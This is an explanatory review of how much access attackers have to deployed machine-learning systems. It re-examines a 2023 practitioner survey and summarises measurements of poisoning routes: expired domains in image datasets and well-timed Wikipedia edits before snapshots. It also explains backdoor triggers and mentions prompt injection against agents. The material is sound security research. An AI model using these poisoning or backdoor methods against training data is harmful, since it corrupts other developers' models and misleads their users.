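# Measuring what access attackers have to deployed machine-learning systems

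## What access does an attack on a machine-learning system need?

A machine-learning system is software that learns its behaviour from examples. Chatbots, spam filters and the systems banks use to stop fraudulent card payments all work this way. This gives attackers options they don't have against ordinary software. They can corrupt the examples, craft an input that the system misjudges, or query it enough times to work out what it has learned. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024.

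Every published attack rests on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A large part of this statement concerns attacker access, meaning the parts of a system that the attacker can read, change or use. A stranger attacking a bank's fraud detector has far less access than a researcher who attacks a model on their own computer and has full access to it. People have tried to measure this difference by surveying practitioners, scanning the internet, examining apps and public datasets, setting up decoy servers and reviewing incident records.

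### A fraud detector from end to end

A card-fraud detector is trained on records of past payments, each labelled fraudulent or genuine. The labels often come from a company's own fraud investigators and sometimes from outside sources such as card issuers, according to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021). Cardholders report some frauds, occasionally weeks after the payment, as *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) notes. Investigators also review a random selection of payments, and according to *FAA Framework* (2025), their findings usually become new rules or retraining data for the detector.

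Outsiders who never see this database can therefore still write to it. Each payment a fraudster makes becomes a record, and a fraud that nobody catches will presumably stay recorded as a genuine payment. Writing enough records to affect the model is much harder. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) observe in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that the training set is generally not online, and that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough payments, given the volume a production system handles every day. They add that retraining can give the most recent payments disproportionate influence, which would make the attacker's task easier.

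Training turns the records into the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it scores a new payment. Model access means having those weights. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) assume that fraudsters may know a detector's general design but not its weights, which change over time. They accept that a skilful attacker could in principle obtain any secret, for instance by deceiving staff, but judge that such thefts would not scale well enough to threaten the whole system.

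*FRAUD-RLA* splits the features of each payment x sent to a running fraud detector into three groups, x = (c, k, u). The fraudster controls c, which includes the amount. They know k, which includes the card number, but cannot change it. They do not know u, which includes earlier payments on the same card or at the same terminal. The detector f combines hand-written rules with a learned classifier and lets the payment through, f(x) = 0, only if both accept it. Query access is the ability to send a model inputs of one's choice, and the fraudster has it only for c.

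The last component is output access, the ability to see the model's answers, with or without choosing the inputs. A fraudster learns whether a payment went through, but even that signal can mislead, because investigators may review the payment later and block the card. Researchers studying attacks on image classifiers usually assume the attacker can send many trial queries before the real attempt, but at a payment terminal every query is a real transaction on a stolen or cloned card. The query budget, the number of queries an attacker can make, therefore depends on how many cards they hold.

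Other systems return even less information. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) calls some machine-learning systems "invisible" to their users. Its example is Facebook's spam detection, where several layers contribute to a decision that is not returned immediately. Spammers can choose their inputs freely but learn little about the model.

### Six attacks and their requirements

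*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 practitioners about access, using questions built around the six attacks that researchers had studied most.

Poisoning and backdoor attacks both take place during training. In poisoning, the attacker alters training samples or labels so that the finished model performs worse. The simplest version is flipping labels, such as marking fraudulent payments as genuine. In a more elaborate version, bilevel poisoning, the attacker searches for the most damaging samples by working out how a model trained on them would behave. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, in the training data. The model then behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. For example, a backdoored fraud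 detector might approve any payment of a specific, unusual amount.

The remaining four attacks target a finished model. Evasion means changing an input so that the model's output is wrong; the changed input is called an adversarial example. In model stealing, the attacker uses the model's outputs to build a working copy without the owner's consent. In membership inference, the attacker uses the model's output to find out whether a record they already hold was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker derives a sensitive attribute of the training data from the model.

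The table gives the requirements that Grosse and colleagues drew from the research literature. "Live inputs" are the inputs the model receives after deployment.

| Attack | Know training data | Know live inputs | Know weights | Alter training samples | Alter labels | Alter live inputs | See outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, bilevel | required | no | sometimes | required | sometimes | no | no |
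| Poisoning, label flip | required | no | sometimes | no | required | no | no |
| Backdoor | required | required | sometimes | required | sometimes | required | no |
| Evasion, white-box | no | required | required | no | no | required | no |
| Evasion, black-box | no | required | no | no | no | required | sometimes |
| Model stealing | no | sometimes | no | no | no | sometimes | required |
| Membership inference | no | required | no | no | no | sometimes | required |
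| Attribute inference | no | no | required | no | no | no | no |

Backdoors require the most access, because the attacker has to reach the system once to plant the trigger and again to use it. However, someone who supplies a model can build the backdoor in beforehand, without access to the victim's training data. Vassilev and colleagues cover such routes by listing control of the model and control of the source code as separate capabilities, but the table has no column for either.

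The last row depends on which definition is used. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attribute inference, which concerns sensitive attributes of individual training records, from property inference, which concerns the training data as a whole, and they classify property inference as possible with query access. Grosse and colleagues use both names for a single attack that works from the weights. A system with public queries and secret weights is therefore open to property inference under Vassilev and colleagues' NIST classification but not under Grosse and colleagues', so two careful studies could count the same system differently.

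In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's parameters to compute gradients, which show how to change an input to push the model towards error most efficiently. A black-box attacker works without the parameters, and either learns from the model's answers or crafts the input on a substitute model and hopes that it also fools the target. Black-box evasion only sometimes requires seeing the target's outputs, because an attacker can craft the input on a substitute without them.

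Papers differ in how they use the terms "white-box" and "black-box". NIST's definition of a white-box attacker includes knowledge of the training data and the architecture. "Black-box" covers both attackers with unlimited queries and attackers with none. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) warn that the division can mislead, since an attacker may know a model's structure without its weights, or have seen part of the training data without knowing which model the defender uses. Researchers call these intermediate cases grey-box. It is safer to measure access to each component separately.

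The six attacks date from a time when most research concerned classifiers. Language models have made new attacks possible, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, list it among seventeen kinds of attack on financial systems, alongside deepfakes aimed at identity checks. They also note that attackers in finance often work through legitimate channels, which makes it hard to tell attackers from users by the access they have.

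### From criticism to measurement

Doubts about the standard threat models became prominent in 2018. Papers on defences commonly assumed that the attacker is given an image and may alter it only so slightly that a person would not notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, called these threat models "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can try to get past an automated copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because the viewers will accept visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues wanted authors to state what the attacker wants, knows and may do, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. They exempted some older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, which had started from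 real opponents.

Two years later, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) still found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to vision models in real deployments, or to models in other domains. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) contrasts more than 2,300 papers from a six-year period with a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) asked for threat models that describe whole systems and put a cost on the attacker's effort, including human labour. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that many of the threats are too unlikely, or too easy to handle by other means, to justify the cost of hardening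 the model. It also defends "lab" threat models as a way to learn what models can and cannot do.

Participants in this debate can talk past one another, because "unrealistic" may refer to any of four things.

Assumed access is the access an attacker has in a paper's threat model. For example, researchers who designed earlier attacks on a banking fraud detector assumed that the fraudster had put malware on the customer's device and could read past payments. Lunghi and colleagues object that this is much harder than stealing or cloning a card. One measures assumed access by reading papers and tabulating their threat models.

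Existing access is what outsiders could do to deployed systems today, whether or not anyone has tried. Security specialists call this exposure. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a claim about exposure when it states that real attackers have no white-box access to deployed network intrusion detectors and that these systems are not meant for outsiders to query. Evidence about exposure comes from practitioner surveys, internet scans, studies of apps and datasets, and providers' disclosures.

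Used access is the access attackers have exploited. Evidence of it comes from incident records, providers' reports of abuse, and honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what intruders do. Harm is the loss that results, and evidence of it comes from incident records, court cases and financial accounts.

Cases in the NIST taxonomy illustrate the differences between demonstrated access, used access and harm. Researchers evaded the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training a model that imitated it. This demonstrated that the necessary access existed, but NIST classes it as a demonstration that led to no attack in the wild. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Those attempts are used access, but the figure does not include how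 many succeeded. A case from 2022 involved harm. According to US federal prosecutors, a man in wigs got fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

Damage from an attack shows that someone used the access, and use shows that the access existed. But an open server does not prove that anyone has entered it, and an empty incident database may mean that nobody attacked, that nobody noticed an attack or that nobody reported one.

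### What a prevalence figure has to state

Prevalence is the share of a population that has a given property. A statement such as "a third of systems let outsiders query the model" has no definite meaning until its author names the population, the attacker and the period.

The population may be systems, companies or people. Grosse and colleagues asked participants who worked on several projects to answer for only one, so their percentages are shares of respondents. A large company with many respondents would count for more than a small one, and the percentages leave out a practitioner's other projects.

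Whether attackers have access to a model can depend on who counts as an attacker. Grosse and colleagues distinguish access within a company, where they include both employees and clients, from access for a "3rd party, or anyone". A paying customer is therefore not a third party in their sense, although other studies count customers as outsiders. Every cardholder queries the fraud detector by making a payment. A bank that regards cardholders as clients could truthfully report that no third party can query its model, even though a thief can query it with a stolen card. The questionnaire's answer options were "accessible to 3rd party", "under access control" and "not accessible at all", and a respondent whose model sits behind a paid account could reasonably be unsure which of the first two to choose.

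The period a measurement covers matters most for query budgets. Grosse and colleagues asked how many outputs a third party can query over the whole time the model is available. A limit of 100 queries in total would stop many published attacks, but a limit of 100 a day allows 36,500 in a year. The date of the measurement also matters, because companies have given the public access to many more language models since the participants answered between April and July 2023.

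## How much access did 271 practitioners report?

About a third of the 271 respondents let third parties query their model and see its outputs, a quarter gave no access, and few gave access to their training data or weights. Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the access that researchers assume attackers have in published work. They concluded that all six attacks are possible against some real systems, but that researchers often assume more access than an attacker would have.

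These percentages depend on some awkward questions and on how the team coded the answers. The share of systems open to black-box evasion rose from 4.1% in the first version of the paper to 34.6% in the final version, although the respondents and their answers were the same.

### How the survey worked

The questionnaire had 43 questions about the respondents and their employers, one of their AI projects, and security. Most questions had fixed answers or a scale. Respondents stayed anonymous because companies may regard information about access as sensitive. Six people with industry experience tested drafts over two rounds, thinking aloud as they filled them in, and understood all but three questions well. The team reworded those three and tried them on four new testers. All ten testers came from the team's networks.

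From 21 April to 6 July 2023, Grosse and colleagues contacted people they knew, advertised on Twitter and LinkedIn, and recruited in Slack groups for machine-learning engineers. They did not pay participants, and they did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Their convenience sample included 271 people, 70 of whom answered only part of the questionnaire. The stated margin of error was about 6%. Of the sample, 34% worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees and 28.4% at companies with more than 1,000. Healthcare accounted for 15.5% of the sample, cybersecurity for 13.7%, and finance and insurance for 4.8%.

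Of the respondents, 51.7% had models in production, while 36% were still evaluating uses, starting development or preparing a model for release. All respondents answered the same questions about access. A model in development usually has no outside users, so its developer could report either that nobody has access or what access customers will have later. Grosse and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a project's stage and the access it allowed. However, they ran 56 such tests and used a strict threshold (p below 0.0009) to avoid chance findings, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

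Eight questions matter most for access. Four asked whether third parties could access the training data, the model's parameters, the "test data" and the model's outputs. Two asked what fraction of the training data and of the test data came from public sources such as the internet. Two more asked how many outputs a third party could observe, and how many it could query over the model's lifetime. Practitioners were allowed to give educated guesses for the fractions and counts.

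Grosse and colleagues did not ask anyone whether their system was open to a particular attack. They inferred it from the answers about components. If R is the set of components that an attack requires, then:

share open to the attack = (respondents reporting third-party access to every component in R) ÷ 271

For a backdoor attack, R contains the training data and the live inputs. A respondent who opens the training data but accepts no queries counts as open to poisoning but not to backdoors. Respondents who skipped a relevant question are counted in the denominator but never in the numerator, which lowers the shares. The formula measures only whether an attacker could attempt the attack, and a system that counts as open may still resist it.

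To learn more about how difficult an attack would be, the team asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 100, how secret their input features were and how likely they were to notice an attack. The team discarded these and two other ratings because the answers spread evenly around 50 and contained too little information to analyse.

### What third parties could reach

In the final version, Grosse and colleagues combined the answers on training data, weights, queries and outputs. The middle column gives their results as shares of the whole sample. The right-hand column gives the same results recalculated as shares of the 203 people who answered all four questions.

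| What third parties could reach | Share of all 271 | Share of the 203 complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | 32.8% | 43.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% | 33.5% |
| Queries only | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Everything except weights | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Everything except training data | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Everything | 1.8% | 2.5% |

Training data and model parameters were each mostly closed to third parties. Of all respondents, 71.6% reported that third parties could not access the training data, and 6.6% reported that it was public. For parameters, the figures were 75.5% and 7.7%. In each case, the rest did not answer.

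The "queries only" row is probably mislabelled. The rows that include queries add up to 46.4% of the sample, but elsewhere the paper reports that only 39.5% of respondents allow queries. The rows that include outputs add up to 39.0%, but the paper reports that outputs are available in 49.1% of cases. Both gaps narrow if the 7.4% in the "queries only" row let third parties see outputs but not send queries. The discussion of model stealing supports this reading, since 44.5% of respondents there give access to outputs but only 35.3% also accept queries. The slides for the conference talk, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), also list outputs without inputs as a common situation.

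The label matters in practice because an attacker who can only send inputs can still attempt evasion using a substitute model. An attacker who can only see outputs cannot attempt evasion this way, but may be able to learn something about the model or its training data.

Combining the components gave the following results for each attack.

| Attack | Third-party access counted | Share of all 271 |
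|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and queries | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Weights and queries | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Queries | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Queries and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Queries and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Weights | 4.8% |

The small percentages represent very few people, since 4.1% of the sample is 11 respondents and 4.7% is 13. The differences between the larger percentages probably mean little. Black-box evasion, model stealing and membership inference need nearly the same access, and in the access patterns above, the figure for queries together with outputs is 39.0%. The lower figures for evasion and stealing seem to exclude systems whose weights are also open. This makes sense for model stealing, because nobody needs to copy a model they can download. The 4.8% for attribute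 inference is lower than the 7.7% with public weights, apparently because it excludes respondents whose training data was also public.

These results cover direct access to the respondent's own system, but an attacker can also work through a supplier. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained, meaning that they continued its training on their own data. Only 24.3% used no third-party models. A third-party model can come with a backdoor, and of the 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey, 12 covered this route. Most respondents (88.8%) also used open-source code, and attackers can tamper with a library that prepares the data or sets a model's initial weights. Grosse and colleagues did not ask what checks respondents ran on outside models or code.

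Grosse and colleagues also looked for characteristics that predict access. Company size, team size and knowledge of security had no significant relationship with access to data, weights or outputs, or with the number of queries allowed. Respondents with more AI experience, and those whose projects were further along, took less of their training data from public sources, but the correlations were weak (−0.23 and −0.24). The researchers suggest that the business model, application or industry may determine access, but they didn't test any of these.

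### One set of answers, two results

The first version of the paper, from November 2023, reports the three answer options separately. Of the people who answered the question about training data, 57.1% said it was not accessible at all, 34.4% said it was under access control, and 8.5% said third parties could access it. For the final version, Grosse and colleagues merged the first two groups and counted the missing answers in the total, which produced the 71.6% and 6.6% above. They treated the weights the same way. The 75.5% whose weights were "not accessible" include 49.8% who gave no access at all and 25.8% who used access control.

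It is hard to tell how many of the people behind that access control were outsiders. In the first version, Grosse and colleagues define access control as access for specific parties such as business partners and clients, and "not accessible" as access only within the company. The printed questionnaire contains neither definition, so the group may mix models sold to the public with databases that only a few employees can open. Counting the whole group as closed may therefore overlook access by paying customers, while counting it all as exposed would overstate outside access.

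The choice has a large effect. In the first version, 3.3% of systems were open to white-box evasion by anyone, and 24.4% were open to it by an attacker with credentials. For backdoors, the shares were 4.4% and 31.7%.

A further problem is that the figures for black-box evasion changed between versions because Grosse and colleagues switched to different questions. The first version gave 4.1% for anyone and 26.6% for an attacker with credentials, while the final version gives a single figure of 34.6%.

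The first version's estimate of query access was inferred from a question on whether third parties could access the "test data". The paper uses this term for live inputs, but most practitioners use it for examples held back to evaluate a model, and the question as printed does not define it. Someone who runs a public chatbot could truthfully answer that their test data is closed, so the estimate was probably too low.

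For the final version, Grosse and colleagues used the question about how many outputs a third party can query. This avoids the confusion over test data, but the question has no option for access control. Respondents whose customers send queries through paid accounts have to choose a number, and some presumably chose the number their customers get. So the result may include customers, even though Grosse and colleagues do not count clients as third parties.

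The final version's figures of 4.1% for white-box evasion and 34.6% for black-box evasion may cover different kinds of outsider. The white-box figure counts only weights that the respondent marked as accessible to a third party, while the black-box figure may also include paying customers. In the first version, Grosse and colleagues used the same access categories for both attacks, and the figures were close, at 3.3% and 4.1% for anyone and 24.4% and 26.6% with credentials. They described access as all-or-nothing at the time. In the final version, they concluded instead that companies usually allow queries and outputs together or give no access.

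The first version is more consistent, but the final version has a clearer question about queries, so neither is enough to determine how much rarer white-box access is. In both, few respondents make their weights available to anyone. The share with any outside access to weights could be anywhere from 7.7% to 33.5%, depending on who was allowed through the access control.

### Public data and data that attackers can alter

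An attacker can tamper with a company's training data without access to its training set by changing the data where the company collects it. Grosse and colleagues therefore looked at how much training data came from public sources. Among respondents whose training data was closed, 47.1% used no public data, about 42% took at least 1% of their data from public sources, and 17.4% took more than half. These percentages are identical in both versions of the paper and fit a group of 121 people, so they probably describe only those who answered "not accessible at all".

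For comparison, the team used a literature review by Cinà and colleagues, which covered 16 poisoning papers and 32 backdoor papers, mostly on images. The team added one more poisoning paper.

| Fraction of training data | Poisoning papers altering this much | Backdoor papers altering this much | Respondents taking this much from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
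| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | – | under 30.3% |

The remaining 20.7% of respondents gave no answer. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers had concentrated on the range between 10% and 30%, which was the least common in practice.

The questionnaire could not measure that range properly. Its printed options go from "10%-15%" straight to "25%-50%", so a respondent who took 20% of their data from public sources had no correct answer to choose. The results skip the same interval. Grosse and colleagues marked their figure of 10.7% as an estimate, and the other results show how they calculated it. Subtracting the missing answers, the respondents with no public data and those with under 10% leaves 28.6% of the sample. Subtracting the 18% that the paper reports for more than half or an unknown amount leaves 10.6% for the options on either side of the gap, which matches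 the estimate apart from rounding.

This estimate includes respondents in the gap who picked a neighbouring option, but not those who chose "I don't know" or skipped the question. The 10.7% is therefore not a firm upper limit, and the survey cannot show that the range is rare.

The comparison also matches the wrong quantities. An attack that alters 10% of the training data requires that the attacker can reach at least 10% of it, so a system that takes 60% of its data from public sources qualifies. The relevant share is therefore everyone at or above the requirement. For a 10% attack, this could be as much as 28.6% of the sample, or 36% of those who answered, counting the respondents who did not know. Grosse and colleagues use the same reasoning when they say that an attack altering 5% of the data could affect 40.6% of cases. Yet their summary of results lists the conditions for poisoning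 and backdoors as rare, which fits direct access to training data much better than access through public sources.

The question asked only where the data came from, so even a correct count of public data would not measure how much data an attacker can alter. A company might download a fixed dataset from a government website, which outsiders can read but not change. Conversely, the fraud detector described earlier may use no public data, yet each fraudster adds records to its training set by making payments. Companies may also filter what they collect, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what quality checks respondents applied to public data.

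### Reported query budgets and the needs of published attacks

Grosse and colleagues also compared how many queries respondents allowed with how many attacks use. They took the attack figures for black-box evasion from a review by Mahmood and colleagues, and for model stealing from a 2023 review by Daryna Oliynyk and two co-authors. The right-hand column below, calculated from the respondents' answers, gives the share of all 271 systems that an attack with a given query requirement could reach.

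| Number of queries | Evasion papers needing this many | Model-stealing papers needing this many | Respondents allowing this many | Systems within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.6% | 28.8–44.4% |
| 100–1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% | 24.0–28.8% |
| 1,000–100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% | 16.6–24.0% |
| Over 100,000 | – | 10 | 1.1% | 15.5–16.6% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.5% | – |

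Most of the evasion attacks needed 100 to 1,000 queries, a budget that only 4.8% of respondents reported. Respondents tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. Grosse and colleagues took this as a sign that researchers had studied uncommon budgets.

As with poisoning, an attack works against every system that allows at least as many queries as it needs. Suppose an attack needs 60 queries. It can reach all the systems that allow 100 or more, which are 4.8% + 7.4% + 1.1% + 15.5% = 28.8% of the sample. Another 15.6% allow fewer than 100, so some of these might allow enough queries for the attack and others too few. If none of them allow 60, the attack reaches 28.8% of systems, and if all of them do, it reaches 44.4%. Grosse and colleagues give this range for attacks needing fewer than 100 queries. The fewer queries an attack needs, the closer it would be to the top of the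 range.

The range counts the 19.1% who did not answer as if nobody could query their systems. Excluding them raises the range to 36–55%.

The same calculation softens the criticism of research that uses large query budgets. An attack that needs tens of thousands of queries could still reach at least 16.6% of the sample, including the 15.5% of respondents who set no limit. Reducing the requirement from 50,000 queries to 50 would raise that minimum to 28.8%, a substantial gain but much smaller than the thousandfold cut in queries might suggest.

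Grosse and colleagues report that 36.5% allowed no queries, but the lowest option in the printed question was "<10". They appear to have relabelled this option as none. When they compared query budgets with the size of the model's inputs, they found three large groups of respondents who allowed fewer than 10 queries, making up 10.7%, 9.3% and 6.3% of the sample, or 26.3% in total. The "under 100" row would be at least that high if it included these groups, but it is only 15.6%, so it must contain only people who chose 10 to 100.

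Most respondents who chose "<10" probably meant zero, since the survey offered no closer answer. But some may have allowed a few queries, and an attacker who crafts an adversarial example on a substitute model may need to submit it only once. The figure for such attacks could therefore be higher than 44.4%.

The final version also gives a second figure for closed systems, which makes their number even less certain. Grosse and colleagues write that 48.1% of respondents had models that third parties could not query and 39.5% had models that they could. They attribute these figures to the same question as the 36.5%, but the two results differ by about 31 people and imply different shares of missing answers, 12.4% of the sample for the 48.1% figure and 19.1% for the 36.5% figure. Confusion between two similar questions may be part of the explanation. One was about how many outputs a third party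 can "observe" and the other about how many it can "query", and respondents could easily overlook the difference. The paper swaps the numbers of these two questions in a later passage. It is therefore safer to treat the share of closed systems as somewhere between a third and a half.

For evasion, the comparison also mixes two units. In their talk, Grosse and colleagues gave the requirement in attack papers as queries "per attack point", or per input the attacker wants to disguise, whereas the survey asked for a lifetime total. A fraudster who needs 200 queries to disguise one payment needs 4,000 to disguise twenty, unless what they learn from one payment helps with the next. A query budget that allows one successful evasion may therefore be too small for a profitable fraud. Model stealing does not have this problem, because the attacker needs to build the copy only once.

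It is also hard to establish what researchers assume. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, which Grosse co-wrote, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found 97 papers on copying the behaviour of models, 47 of which attacked image classifiers. Only a small fraction of the 47 stated their threat model explicitly. The team had to reconstruct most of the others from the experiments, and some experiments did not follow the stated threat model. A query budget reconstructed this way shows how many queries the researchers used, but they may not have believed that a real attacker would have that many, and the attack might have worked with fewer.

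An attack also depends on more than the number of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues recorded what data the attacker starts with, ranging from samples resembling the original training data to no real data, and what the model returns for each query. Some attacks work with only the predicted class, while others use the probability of every class or an explanation of the prediction. Two systems that each allow 1,000 queries can therefore give an attacker very different amounts of information. Grosse and colleagues had planned to ask respondents whether they withheld such details, but dropped the question after the pretests because it did not suit every type of system.

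### The evidence since 2023

No later survey appears to have repeated these questions, so the figures still describe systems as they were in 2023.

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, came closest to repeating the 2023 survey. They asked 106 healthcare workers in the United States how realistic certain attacks seemed and how feasible it would be for attackers to gain capabilities such as control over training data. These questions were about attackers in general, whereas the 2023 survey asked what respondents' own systems allowed. Most of the healthcare workers could not have answered that question. Nurses made up 24.5% of the sample and pharmacists 15.1%, and only one participant was a healthcare IT administrator. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) includes a questionnaire that asks about people's experience, their awareness of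 threats and whether they had met a security problem in a project, but not about which components outsiders can reach.

Attack research has since moved towards systems that the 2023 questions did not cover. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covers attacks on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. Of 77 attack papers that stated the attacker's access to the model, 51.9% assumed the attacker could only query it, and another 27.3% assumed no access at all. Most of these papers therefore assume little access, although the survey notes that black-box attacks are also easier to study. Some of the papers require other kinds of access, such as running the agent's tools (5.8%), sending messages between agents (3.5%) or writing to an agent's memory (2.3%). A new practitioner survey would need to ask about each of these separately, because outsiders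 may be able to write text that an agent reads even when its weights and training data are completely closed.

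## How much of the training data can outsiders change?

A company that restricts access to its training set may still train on text and images that outsiders can change at the source. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how much of their data was public, but not how much of it outsiders could alter. Other researchers have measured that share by studying the sources.

### From a public page to a training set

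Most text for training large language models comes from crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages and save a copy of each. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly publishes such copies, supplies 97% of the documents available for the open training set Dolma 3. Developers extract the main text from each copy, filter out pages that seem low-quality, and train on the rest. To change the training data, an outsider has to edit their own page or post on someone else's before the crawler visits it, and the altered text has to survive extraction and filtering.

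Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to scrape its live site. Instead, it publishes snapshots of all its articles, which developers train on. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when the copying program reached it. An outsider who edits an article shortly before then can therefore change the training data, even if editors soon revert the edit.

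Outsiders have much more time to change large image datasets. Many maintainers publish only a list of links and captions because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users download the pictures themselves, perhaps years later, and get whatever is at the links by then. Whoever controls a linked site can change the picture after the dataset's release, but not the caption.

### Lapsed domains in image datasets

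Website owners rent their domain names, and when they stop paying, anyone can take them over. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how many domains in ten image datasets had expired. In May and August 2022, they looked up every domain in each dataset, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out domains held by speculators, which are often expensive. They then calculated what share of the images an attacker could control for $1,000 by buying the domains with the most images per dollar first.

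The table shows seven of the ten datasets. The last two columns are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
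| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for the ten datasets, which does not match its table. The percentages are small in both, but a small share of a large dataset can be many images. For LAION-2B-en, 0.01% is about 232,000 images, while 0.61% of FaceScrub is about 600. At July 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, cost $60 a year.

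An attack may need to change far fewer images than outsiders can. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M, kept the original captions, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of trials.

Older datasets had more expired domains, but new ones were exposed too. The team checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would buy expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links, and some of the domains had lapsed in the meantime.

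Altered pictures matter only if people still download them, so Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests for twelve months, answering each image request with an error message. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and made few unrelated requests. Even with this strict rule, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

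To see whether someone had already done this, the team also searched for domains that had changed both owner and pictures. They found one in CC-3M, whose new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, where they inspected a few thousand of the 4.1 million domains with at least one changed image. This check could have missed a small attack.

These figures describe 2022 and 2023, and maintainers have since made changes. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that no longer match if a file changes. Carlini and colleagues added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they logged. The check only protects people who switch it on, and they lose a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original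 hashes. A website that resizes a harmless picture causes the same mismatch as an attacker who replaces it. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes, and between 0.09% and 0.24% of their data was on expired domains.

Nobody appears to have repeated the domain count in 2025 or 2026. A new count would also be hard to apply to current models, because developers now disclose less about their training data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that Stability AI said it had trained early versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on LAION datasets, but described the training data for a 2024 version only as "a wide variety of data".

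### Edits just before a Wikipedia snapshot

Carlini and colleagues measured the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots and reversions without making any edits themselves. At the time of the study, the English edition produced a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, going through the articles in a predictable order over nearly a day. Using public edit records, the team could usually predict to within about half an hour when the process would reach a given article. They also studied 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the bad edit.

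From these two measurements, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. However, their formula gives the average chance that a single well-timed edit to an article ends up in the snapshot. An attacker would have to edit every article to alter 6.5% of them, and they expected bans and limits on editing to prevent that. If an attacker tried to alter a few hundred articles, about one attempt in fifteen would work. The estimate does not include repeated attempts on the same article, which could improve the odds.

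Of 35 other Wikipedia language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. Datasets in languages other than English also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

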